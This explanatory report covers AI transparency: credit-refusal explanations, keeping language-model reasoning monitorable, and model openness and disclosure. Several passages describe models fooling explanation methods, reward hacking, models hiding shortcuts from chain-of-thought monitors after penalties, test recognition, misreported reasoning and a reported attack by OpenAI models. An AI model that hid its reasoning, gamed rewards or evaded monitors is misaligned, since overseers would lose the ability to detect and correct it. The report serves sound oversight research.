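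The result also depends on the baseline, which is the group the method compares the applicant with. Suppose a model adds 4 points of risk for every 10 percentage points of debt relative to income and subtracts 1 point for every year in the job. An applicant has debts of 40% of income and has been in the job for two years.

| Comparison group | Average debt | Average years in job | Points from debt | Points from job |
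|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 35% | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 20% | 3 | 8 | 1 |

This applicant's main problem is tenure when compared with all applicants, but debt when compared with people who barely got a loan. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts either comparison, so a lender could choose whichever gives the more convenient reasons. Lenders that use interpretable models face the same choice, because even with a scorecard they must compare the applicant's points with other people's. People who narrowly passed are probably the better comparison group for a refusal letter, since applicants want to know what separated them from approval. Whichever group the lender chooses, it should fix that choice in advance and record it with each decision.

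### How a model can hide a biased input

LIME and many versions of SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which they make by mixing values from different people. Some of these cases are implausible, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues used this weakness to build models for which both methods gave misleading explanations. Each model used a detector to tell real people from artificial cases, then applied a rule based on race or sex to the real people and a rule based on a harmless input to the rest. The explanations often listed the harmless input as the main reason for a decision, even though it had no effect on decisions about real people.

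Few lenders would do this on purpose, but an auditor can't rule it out from the explanations alone. A simple defence is to test the model on real records, by comparing approval rates between groups and looking for pairs of applicants who differ only in the suspect input.

A lender can also hide bias by accident. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in credit decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A Shapley value would correctly show that "rental history" was the reason for a refusal, but the applicant could not tell that using it disadvantages one group. Only a comparison between groups would reveal the problem, as with an EBM's curves, and fewer lenders will feel obliged to make one now that Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact.

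### Whether recipients can use what they receive

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help anyone judge the decision. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes work by three German researchers who argue that the most popular methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, show whether a decision was wrong. Their basic point is sound. If a clerk typed a debt of $30,000 as $300,000, the Shapley value for debt would be large, and it would be correct for the figure in the system. The applicant can find the mistake only if the letter includes that figure. This is a good reason to send the data along with the reasons, which are still useful because they show applicants which of 14 figures to check first.

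Staff who read explanations all day aren't necessarily better at spotting bad ones. Ramachandram and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found lay people based their trust on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while experts based theirs on how well it fitted what they already believed. A loan officer who expects debt to be the problem may approve any explanation that mentions debt, so the lender shouldn't use its officers' approval as evidence that its explanations are faithful to the model.

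Most of this research is about the explanation methods themselves, so a lender that wants to know whether its letter helps applicants better understand and dispute decisions has to test that letter.

### A check before release

The large lender can run four tests on its boosted trees and draft letter. The numbers are illustrative.

| Test | What the lender does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Recalculates the reasons for 300 refusals 20 times, drawing a new random sample from the same comparison group each time | The main reason is the same in at least 19 of the 20 runs for 285 refusals |
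| Faithfulness | Replaces the model with ten hand-written rules, including one that secretly uses age, and runs the explanation method on them | The method finds the true main reason in at least 95% of cases, and identifies age |
| Outcome | Changes the stated reasons in 300 real refusals to the values of a similar approved customer, and reruns the model | All 300 become approvals |
| Comprehension | Gives 100 people the new letter and 100 the old one, with a planted data error in half of each group's files | Readers of the new letter find clearly more errors, without disputing more correct records |

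If two reasons keep swapping places in the stability test, the lender can combine them, as with the EBM. If all the results vary, the lender probably needs a larger comparison sample.

The faithfulness test uses hand-written rules because nobody knows the true reasons for the boosted trees' decisions. The lender can check the method's answer against a known rule. Success on ten rules doesn't prove that the method works on the real model, which may be more complicated, so the outcome test uses the real model.

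In the outcome test, the lender has to change all the stated reasons together. In the example with three inputs, changing either debt or late payments alone would have left the applicant at 35%, so the lender might have wrongly concluded that neither mattered. A case can also fail the test because the applicant was far above the limit and had more problems than fit in a letter. The lender may still list the principal reasons, but it must not imply that fixing them would have been enough. The lender should leave out refusals that came from a loan officer or a fixed policy rule, because the model's reasons don't explain them.

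For the comprehension test, suppose the lender counts the readers who correctly decide whether their file contains an error and, if so, which record to dispute. If 70 of the 100 people with the new letter succeed, compared with 50 of the 100 with the old one, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 33, which would be good evidence of an improvement. With 20 people in each group, the same percentages could easily be due to chance.

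The lender should run all four tests before it commits to boosted trees, because the expected savings depend on explaining refusals correctly. If the trees keep failing the faithfulness or outcome test, the EBM is the better choice, even for a lender with 100,000 applications a year. The lender should repeat the first three tests whenever it retrains the model, and the fourth when it rewrites the letter.

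## Keeping a language model open to inspection

Unlike a lender, the language-model company has no equally capable interpretable model it could use instead. But its design and training choices affect how much its staff, customers and auditors can find out later, and some of those choices are irreversible.

### What written reasoning can reveal

A language model's written reasoning is often called its chain of thought (CoT). The model produces text one token at a time, and each token passes through a fixed number of processing layers. If a problem takes more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as input for later tokens. Reading this text can reveal how the model reached its answer, because the text is part of the calculation. On an easy problem, the model can work out the answer within the layers, so the text may play no part in reaching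 it.

Developers use a model's written reasoning to supervise it when it works on its own. For *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers had one model check another's reasoning for reward hacks during programming tasks. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn the reward in training without doing the task, such as editing a test so that faulty code passes. Reading the reasoning worked far better than watching only actions and outputs, even though the monitoring model was weaker than the one it monitored.

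A model's written reasoning is also useful after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a policy researcher who says that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

### How often the reasoning omits what mattered

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually use hints. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

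In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts in which the correct answer to every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often and wrote plausible justifications that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. For many kinds of hint, the rate was below 20%.

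Those hints were easy to use, since the model only had to copy an answer. Later that year, researchers at the evaluation group METR made the hints harder, so that a model had to do some calculation to benefit from them, and the reasoning then nearly always included the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserted errors into a model's reasoning and let it continue, to see whether the errors carried through to the answer. On some problems the model bypassed the faulty steps, and how much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied with the difficulty of the task.

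Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long programming job than about why a chatbot recommended one phone over another. The company shouldn't offer this reasoning to users as the explanation of a simple answer.

A model may also mention an influence in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap in open-weight models. When it occurs, users who see only the answer know less than an auditor who can also read the reasoning.

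The company can run these tests itself. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, comes with its code, prompts and annotations. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets that OpenAI uses to measure monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect particular behaviour, such as a reward hack, from the reasoning. Their score is

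g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

If a monitor flags 90 of 100 runs that contain a shortcut and passes 80 of 100 clean runs, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, so a monitor can't score well by flagging indiscriminately.

OpenAI used this score in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor but costs more to run. A developer could offer the smaller model to customers who need a record of the steps, such as a firm that lets the model change its accounts.

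### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

A developer who finds shortcuts by reading a model's reasoning may be tempted to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions one. OpenAI tested this in its 2025 experiments. The models became more capable and better behaved under light training pressure, but under stronger pressure they kept taking shortcuts and stopped mentioning them.

Google later made a similar mistake by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

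*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% figure is for hacking-related terms in the reasoning. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

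Suppose the 26% means that the model took 26% more shortcuts:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The model had become worse, and the number of shortcuts not visible in its reasoning had quadrupled. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have counted 80 shortcuts instead of 89 and concluded that the model had improved.

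OpenAI has also graded written reasoning by accident, and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on how well it could monitor the models. OpenAI's evidence mostly persuaded Redwood Research's reviewer, who wrote in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that it removed about 80% of the extra concern. The two companies' results are compatible if, as the 2025 experiments suggest, the damage depends on how strong the pressure is and how long it lasts.

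The company should give its graders only the final answer, and test that they receive nothing else. Before each run, an engineer can take 1,000 answers, swap the reasoning attached to them and grade them again. If any score changes, some of the reasoning is leaking into the reward. The test takes perhaps an afternoon. Google and OpenAI both let reasoning leak into the reward by mistake, despite having far more staff.

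Separating the two doesn't fully protect the reasoning. Jacob Drori and colleagues found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) that penalising only the final output can also make the reasoning less informative, because the same weights produce both. The company should therefore measure monitorability before and after each training stage and keep the copy of the model from before any sharp drop.

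Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a further training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which for a prompt X, reasoning C and output Y is

I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

H measures uncertainty, so the formula measures how much easier the output is to predict after reading the reasoning. Their method doesn't need a monitor during training, which avoids the problem in the Google run. It improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose reasoning they had deliberately made less monitorable in different ways.

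This result from early December 2026 is promising, but reasoning can help predict an answer without revealing its cause. Reasoning that argues for answer C makes C easy to predict even if it omits the professor's hint. The company shouldn't rely on the repair instead of keeping the reasoning out of the reward.

### Reasoning in numbers instead of text

The design of the model also affects how much of its reasoning appears as text. In an ordinary transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, each token passes through the layers once. A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, sends it through some of the layers several times before producing any text. This can save computing power, but the result of each pass is a long list of numbers that nobody can read directly. Coconut, a 2024 design by Meta researchers, goes further by feeding such lists back into the model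 in place of words, so whole steps of reasoning never become text.

In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI used loops in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines if the report was true. Several other critics worried less about Astra than about competitors copying and extending the technique. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the loops to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, expected monitoring to become harder anyway "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

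Pachocki had co-written the warning the critics had in mind, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper called the ability to monitor reasoning fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the paper also asked developers to report on this.

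OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much the loops contributed to the decline. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) questions whether loops are related to hidden reasoning at all. Every transformer does calculations in its layers that it doesn't write out, and a loop resembles adding more layers.

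Later research partly supports both sides. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect signs of poor monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes there. Some changes of architecture increased the first, which supports the critics. So did lower perplexity, which supports Pachocki. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

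perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of a text with N tokens. At a perplexity of 8, a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The purpose of pre-training is to lower perplexity, so the company can't avoid the effect without building a worse model. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning.

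draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task their models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. This seems a cheap and useful disclosure. If the company considers loops, it can run the same tests on two small trial models, one with loops and one without, before it commits to a design.

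New tests will keep appearing after a model is released. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its written reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. A developer that keeps working copies of its old models can run new tests on them.

### Language models built to be readable

In an ordinary language model, each weight can contribute to many unrelated tasks, so it is hard to isolate the part of the model responsible for any one of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI tried to prevent this by forcing most weights to zero during training. Each unit then has only a few connections, and the remaining weights form small groups, or circuits, that a person can trace.

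In Python code, quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark it began with, and one circuit produces the correct closing mark. One unit detects that there is a quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and a later step copies the result to the end of the text. To measure the size of the circuits, the researchers removed every part of the network that a task did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers instead removed only the circuits and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the tasks collapsed, which showed that the model relied on the circuits for those tasks.

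*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones, which was not true of ordinary models.

OpenAI's researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability, and they had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. If the lower ratio held for the language-model company's planned model, a sparse version of equal ability would take 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations, 24 times California's threshold for frontier models.

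Using the method to study an ordinary model may be cheaper. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal numbers. The company could try this after training its main model, although the readable sparse copy is useful only as far as the translation is accurate.

Concept-based language models have reached a larger size. They force much of each prediction through a list of concepts, many of which have names. For a possible next word w, the model's score is roughly

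score(w) = Σ aₖ × cₖ(w) + r(w)

Here aₖ is how strongly concept k is active, cₖ(w) is how much that concept favours the word, and r(w) is a remainder that belongs to no concept. Suppose a support chatbot gives the word "refund" a score of 2.8, with 2.1 from the concept "payment dispute", 0.4 from the concept "apology" and 0.3 from the remainder. Staff could see that the model was treating the conversation as a payment dispute, and correct the model if the conversation was about something else.

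In February 2026 the startup Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model of this kind with 8 billion weights, and said it had about 90% of the ability of comparable models. This design loses much less ability than sparse weights do, but it also explains less of the model's computation. The sum is exact, like the lender's scorecard, but an ordinary network still computes whether "payment dispute" is active, and nobody can follow that step. The model also learned many of its concepts by itself, so a person has to guess what they mean. Such a model might be good enough for a customer-service firm, whose tasks are narrow, but a company competing with the leading general-purpose models probably can't accept even a 10% loss of ability.

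### Analysing a finished model's internals

A company that trains an ordinary model can still study its activations, the numbers that pass between layers as it runs. The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the user's request is harmful. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses probes to decode answers that a model has committed to before it writes out its reasoning. If a probe can predict the answer at that point, the reasoning may be a justification for an answer already chosen. The researchers also altered the activations to steer the answer, which is a stronger test because a probe alone can pick up information that the model never uses.

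Other methods try to trace a whole calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school, instead of the method it had used.

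The researchers got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also traced a simplified replacement for the model, which misses part of what the original does. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into readable features, were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. The team shifted effort away from the autoencoders.

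These methods are already good enough to support some claims in published reports. For its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to recognising a test, and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Readers could conclude that ordinary test results made the model look a little too good. Such findings are specific, and the company should word its own in the same way. The numbers here are illustrative:

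| The evidence supports | The evidence does not support |
|---|---|
| "A probe flagged 940 of 1,000 harmful requests and 30 of 1,000 harmless ones, all new to it." | "The model always recognises harmful requests." |
| "Suppressing this feature changed the answer in 82 of 100 prompts." | "This feature explains the model's answers." |
| "We looked for signs of deception with three methods and found none. The same methods found 7 of 10 problems that we planted in test models." | "The model is not deceptive." |

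The planted problems matter most when a company reports that it found nothing, because without them readers can't tell whether the search would have found a problem if there were one. Outsiders can repeat these analyses only if they have the weights or special access to them.

### Citations, confidence and tracing

Most users will never look at a model's internals. The company can give them something to check by designing three features into its product.

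A source citation lets users verify a claim without knowing how the model produced it. The usual method is to search for documents, give them to the model and have it cite them in its answer. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four early AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the engines' sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from four AI assistants and found serious sourcing problems in 31%.

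Current products may do better, but the company needs to measure its own. It can have two people check 300 cited sentences against their sources before each release. It should also store the retrieved text with each answer, because web pages change and a month later a link may no longer support the claim.

Training can weaken the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the probabilities the model gave its answers to exam questions with how often those answers were right. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points after pre-training and 7.4 points after the later stages of training, which made the model more helpful. A company that keeps a copy of the pre-trained model can at least measure how much the gap has grown.

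Developers can also train for accurate confidence. Mehul Damani and colleagues did so in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) with this reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and q is the model's stated confidence. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on some type of question. If its stated confidence is 70%, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. At 95%, the penalty rises to about 0.27, because each wrong answer adds a much larger penalty. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the stated confidence matches the model's true accuracy. In the experiments, stated confidence became much more reliable with no loss of accuracy. The method needs questions with known answers, so it is harder to apply to advice or long essays.

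Tracing connects a model's output to its training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of training tokens within seconds for passages that match the output word for word. A user who sees a suspicious statistic can find out whether it appeared in the training data and on what kind of page. But a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the output, since the model may have learned the same fact from many other passages.

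Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code in which the researchers had renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than a rival method on mean reciprocal rank, which gives 100% if the true source comes first in the results, 50% if second, and so on. A company could therefore use such a tool to find copied passages, but a search without matches wouldn't show that the model's code was original.

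Tracing requires the complete training text, so the customer-service firm can't offer it for its base model unless that model is fully open. The language-model company can run the tool internally without releasing its training text, as long as it has kept that text.

### Which choices the company can reverse

| Design choice | What it preserves or destroys | Can the company reverse it after training? |
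|---|---|---|
| Keep written reasoning out of the reward | Preserves mentions of shortcuts | Yes, a later run can still add a penalty |
| Penalise what the reasoning contains | Destroys mentions of shortcuts while the shortcuts continue | Partly, by returning to an earlier copy; repair by further training has worked in research models |
| Reason in loops or lists of numbers | Moves steps out of readable text | No, changing the design generally means training again |
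| Use a smaller model that reasons for longer | Preserves more readable steps, at a higher running cost | Yes, if the company has trained both sizes |
| Force most weights to zero | Preserves circuits that people can trace; costs at least 100 times the computing power | No, but the company can train a sparse companion to an ordinary model later |
| Route predictions through concepts | Preserves an exact sum of concepts; costs some ability | No, for a model trained this way from the start |
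| Delete copies from earlier training stages | Destroys the means to trace when a behaviour appeared or to apply new tests | No |
| Add source citations | Preserves a way to check claims | Yes, the company can add or remove them at any time |
| Train for helpfulness without checking confidence | Can destroy the match between confidence and accuracy | Largely, by further training on questions with known answers |
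| Delete the training text | Destroys the means to trace outputs to it | No; if the text survives, the company can build the search index later |

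## Deciding how open the model will be

If the language-model company is unsure whether to publish its model's weights, it should keep them private at first and set a date to reconsider. It can still publish them later, but once it does, it can't take them back, because it has no control over the copies people have downloaded.

Whatever a developer withholds also limits what firms that build on its model can tell their own customers. The customer-service firm should therefore consider openness when it chooses which model to build on, before it decides what it will release.

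### From a closed service to a fully open model

Models range from closed services to fully open models, with open-weight models in between. A closed service runs on the developer's computers, and customers send it questions and receive answers. Two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model, in September 2025. The Allen Institute for AI released another, OLMo 3, two months later.

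*The Model Openness Framework*, which Matt White and colleagues published in 2024, divides open models into three classes. A Class III model, the least open, comes with its final weights, architecture, test results and documents describing the model and its data. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I adds the training data, the code that prepared the data, and copies of the model from earlier in training. A model released with only its weights doesn't qualify for any class.

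The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in the same year. It requires the weights, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to release data they can't legally share, but they must describe it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which included the required information about data. When a developer calls a model "open", it usually means only that people can download the weights.

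| What the developer releases | What an outsider can check | What the outsider still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed service | How the model answers chosen questions | Its internals; whether it is still the model that someone tested last month |
| Weights | The same, on a copy that never changes; activations; the effects of further training | What text it learned from; whether it had already seen the test questions |
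| Weights and code | Also the developer's test scores, and what the training procedure rewarded | What text it learned from |
| Weights, code, data and earlier copies | Also whether a website or test question is in the data, and when a behaviour appeared | Whether the released data are complete, unless the outsider repeats the training |

Hardly anyone could afford to repeat the training. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. With copies of the model saved during training, an outsider can run a cheaper check by training one copy on the next 1% of the data and comparing the result with the developer's next copy. The two won't match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently, but a large difference would suggest that something is missing from the released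 data or code.

### What a fine-tuner can't find out

The customer-service firm can describe its own support conversations, tests and settings. For some other facts it depends entirely on its supplier:

| What the firm can't establish itself | What to ask the supplier for |
|---|---|
| Whether the training text includes a shop's website or a customer's personal details | A training-data summary, and answers about named websites within ten working days |
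| Whether the developer trained on the outputs of another company's model | A list of those models |
| How much computing power training took, which the EU's one-third rule depends on | A figure accurate to within a factor of two |
| Whether the model had already seen the public test questions that the firm uses to compare models | The method and result of any search for them |
| Whether training penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning | A description of what the graders could see |
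| When an unwanted behaviour first appeared | Tests on the supplier's earlier copies |

Having the weights helps the firm only a little in finding out what the model was trained on. If the firm gets the model to reproduce a page from a shop's website, the page was almost certainly in the training text, but if the model doesn't reproduce it, the firm has learned very little, because models don't memorise most of their training text.

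If a supplier doesn't disclose how it trained its model, the firm can also be drawn into disputes about that training. In July 2026 a White House official said that the Chinese company Moonshot had built its model Kimi K3 by distilling US models, meaning training on their outputs (Stan, 2026, *White House*). A firm that fine-tunes Kimi K3 cannot tell its customers whether this is true.

The contract should also let the firm pass the supplier's answers on to shops and regulators, since otherwise they are of little use to the firm. The supplier should keep each version available for three years and give 90 days' notice of changes. It should also mark each question it doesn't answer as "not recorded" or "withheld", so the firm knows not to ask again for facts that were never recorded. Some suppliers offer to cover the cost of copyright claims instead of answering. That protects the firm's finances,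 but doesn't help it tell a shop whether the shop's text is in the data.

Most developers of open-weight models won't negotiate with a small firm that downloads their model for free. The firm has to accept the standard licence, which usually excludes any warranty, so it needs to look for answers to its questions about a model before choosing it.

The firm gives up little ability by choosing open weights. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 scored three points below the best closed model on a broad index of benchmarks and cost 60% as much. Fully open models are further behind, but they may be good enough for customer service. Suppose the firm tests two candidates on 500 old conversations, and the fully open model handles 430 correctly while the best open-weight model handles 440. A difference that small could be due to chance, and the fully open model would let the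 firm answer every question in the table.

### What the largest developers disclose

The most thorough comparison of what suppliers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough and nothing otherwise.

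Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover its use, such as usage policies, monitoring and numbers of users. Many of the data indicators cover only the five largest sources. A company can also get a point for saying that it lacks a fact and naming the party that has it, which is a good rule for the customer-service firm to follow with its shops.

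The researchers contacted 23 companies, seven of which wrote reports on their flagship models. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases. The companies then had a chance to respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

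| Company | Score | Flagship model's weights | Main customers | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Open | Businesses | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Closed | Businesses | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Open | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Closed | Both | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | Closed | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Closed | Businesses | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Closed | Both | Company |
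| DeepSeek | 32 | Open | Both | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | Open | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Open | Both | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | Closed | Both | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | Closed | Consumers | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | Closed | Both | Researchers |

The companies' average score was about 41. They disclosed least about resources, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, and only IBM and Writer said what their models cost. IBM said its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

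A buyer can't assume that a developer that releases its model's weights discloses much else. The median open-weight developer scored 32 points and the median closed developer 37. Open-weight developers had the higher average, 50 compared with 35, because of IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far better known, averaged 30.

The type of customer made a bigger difference. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, and the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know more about a model because they take on some of its risks. If so, the customer-service firm may learn more by asking than it expects, at least from a supplier it pays.

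### Did transparency really fall?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 a year later. Part of the fall may come from stricter scoring. The researchers introduced 55 new indicators, revised 36 and kept nine unchanged. Previously, a company could get a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

The researchers also scored a different set of companies. The nine that appeared in both years fell by five or six points on average, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Most of the 17-point drop therefore comes from scoring different companies.

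The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This matters because a company writing its own report can reveal facts that no researcher could find. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta used to say how many chips it trained on but now gives only the chip type and the total hours. IBM and Writer gained 31 and 16 points under the stricter indicators, so it was still possible for companies to raise their scores.

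The 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. It predicts that the EU's training-data summaries will raise scores in the next edition. The Index gives every indicator the same weight, so a company gets as many points for disclosing its water use as for testing its model's risks before release. A buyer should look at the individual indicators that matter to it. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects all 13 reports, and the language-model company could use IBM's as a template.

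### Reasons to withhold information

Companies most often cite trade secrets. Anthropic answered 27 of the Index's indicators with the same sentence about protecting its intellectual property. Google gave a more specific argument, which is that competitors can combine several harmless-looking numbers. The formula for training compute shows how. If the language-model company publishes its 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations and its 200 billion weights, a competitor can work out the amount of training text:

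D = C / (6 × N) = (2.4 × 10²⁵) / (6 × 2 × 10¹¹) = 20 trillion tokens

This is a good reason to avoid publishing exact figures together, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing. If the company says only that training took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, even a competitor who knows the number of weights can only estimate that the training text was between 8 and 83 trillion tokens. Customers would still learn which legal tier the model is in. IBM's example is a weaker reply to Google than it looks, because IBM's small model has fewer secrets that a leading developer would want. xAI also makes a trade-secret argument in its lawsuit against AB 2013.

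Personal data justify more secrecy. The lender can't publish its table of customers, and the customer-service firm can't publish its support conversations. Even publishing only the weights can expose personal data. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early language model, to output people's names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training text.

The firm can test for this by planting 100 invented names and phone numbers in the conversations before training, then trying to make the finished model complete them. If the model completes any, the firm shouldn't publish the weights. Even if it completes none, the true share of such details it would complete could still be about 3%. The developers of Apertus used a training method that makes word-for-word recall less likely. They also provide a filter that removes personal data from the model's output when people have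 asked for deletion. They advise users to download a new version of the filter every six months, but can't make them do so.

A developer can still describe its data. It can publish the number of conversations, the period they cover and how it removed names, and it can let an auditor read a sample on the developer's premises.

Misuse is the best reason to keep weights private. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, and the developer can't revoke their access. If a model can help someone break into computer networks, releasing the weights so that outside researchers can study its internals probably isn't worth the risk, since they can study it on the developer's own computers.

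The security argument is much weaker for documents. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason to withhold other information. Google argues that details about data sources would help attackers plant harmful text in those sources. A developer can reduce that risk by waiting to name sources until it has finished collecting from them. It should withhold prompts that defeat its safeguards, but it can publish how often those prompts worked.

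Companies also worry about being sued. A developer that names the sources of its training data gives copyright holders evidence that a more secretive competitor may avoid giving them. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one case over books. Fear of lawsuits may also explain why 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out.

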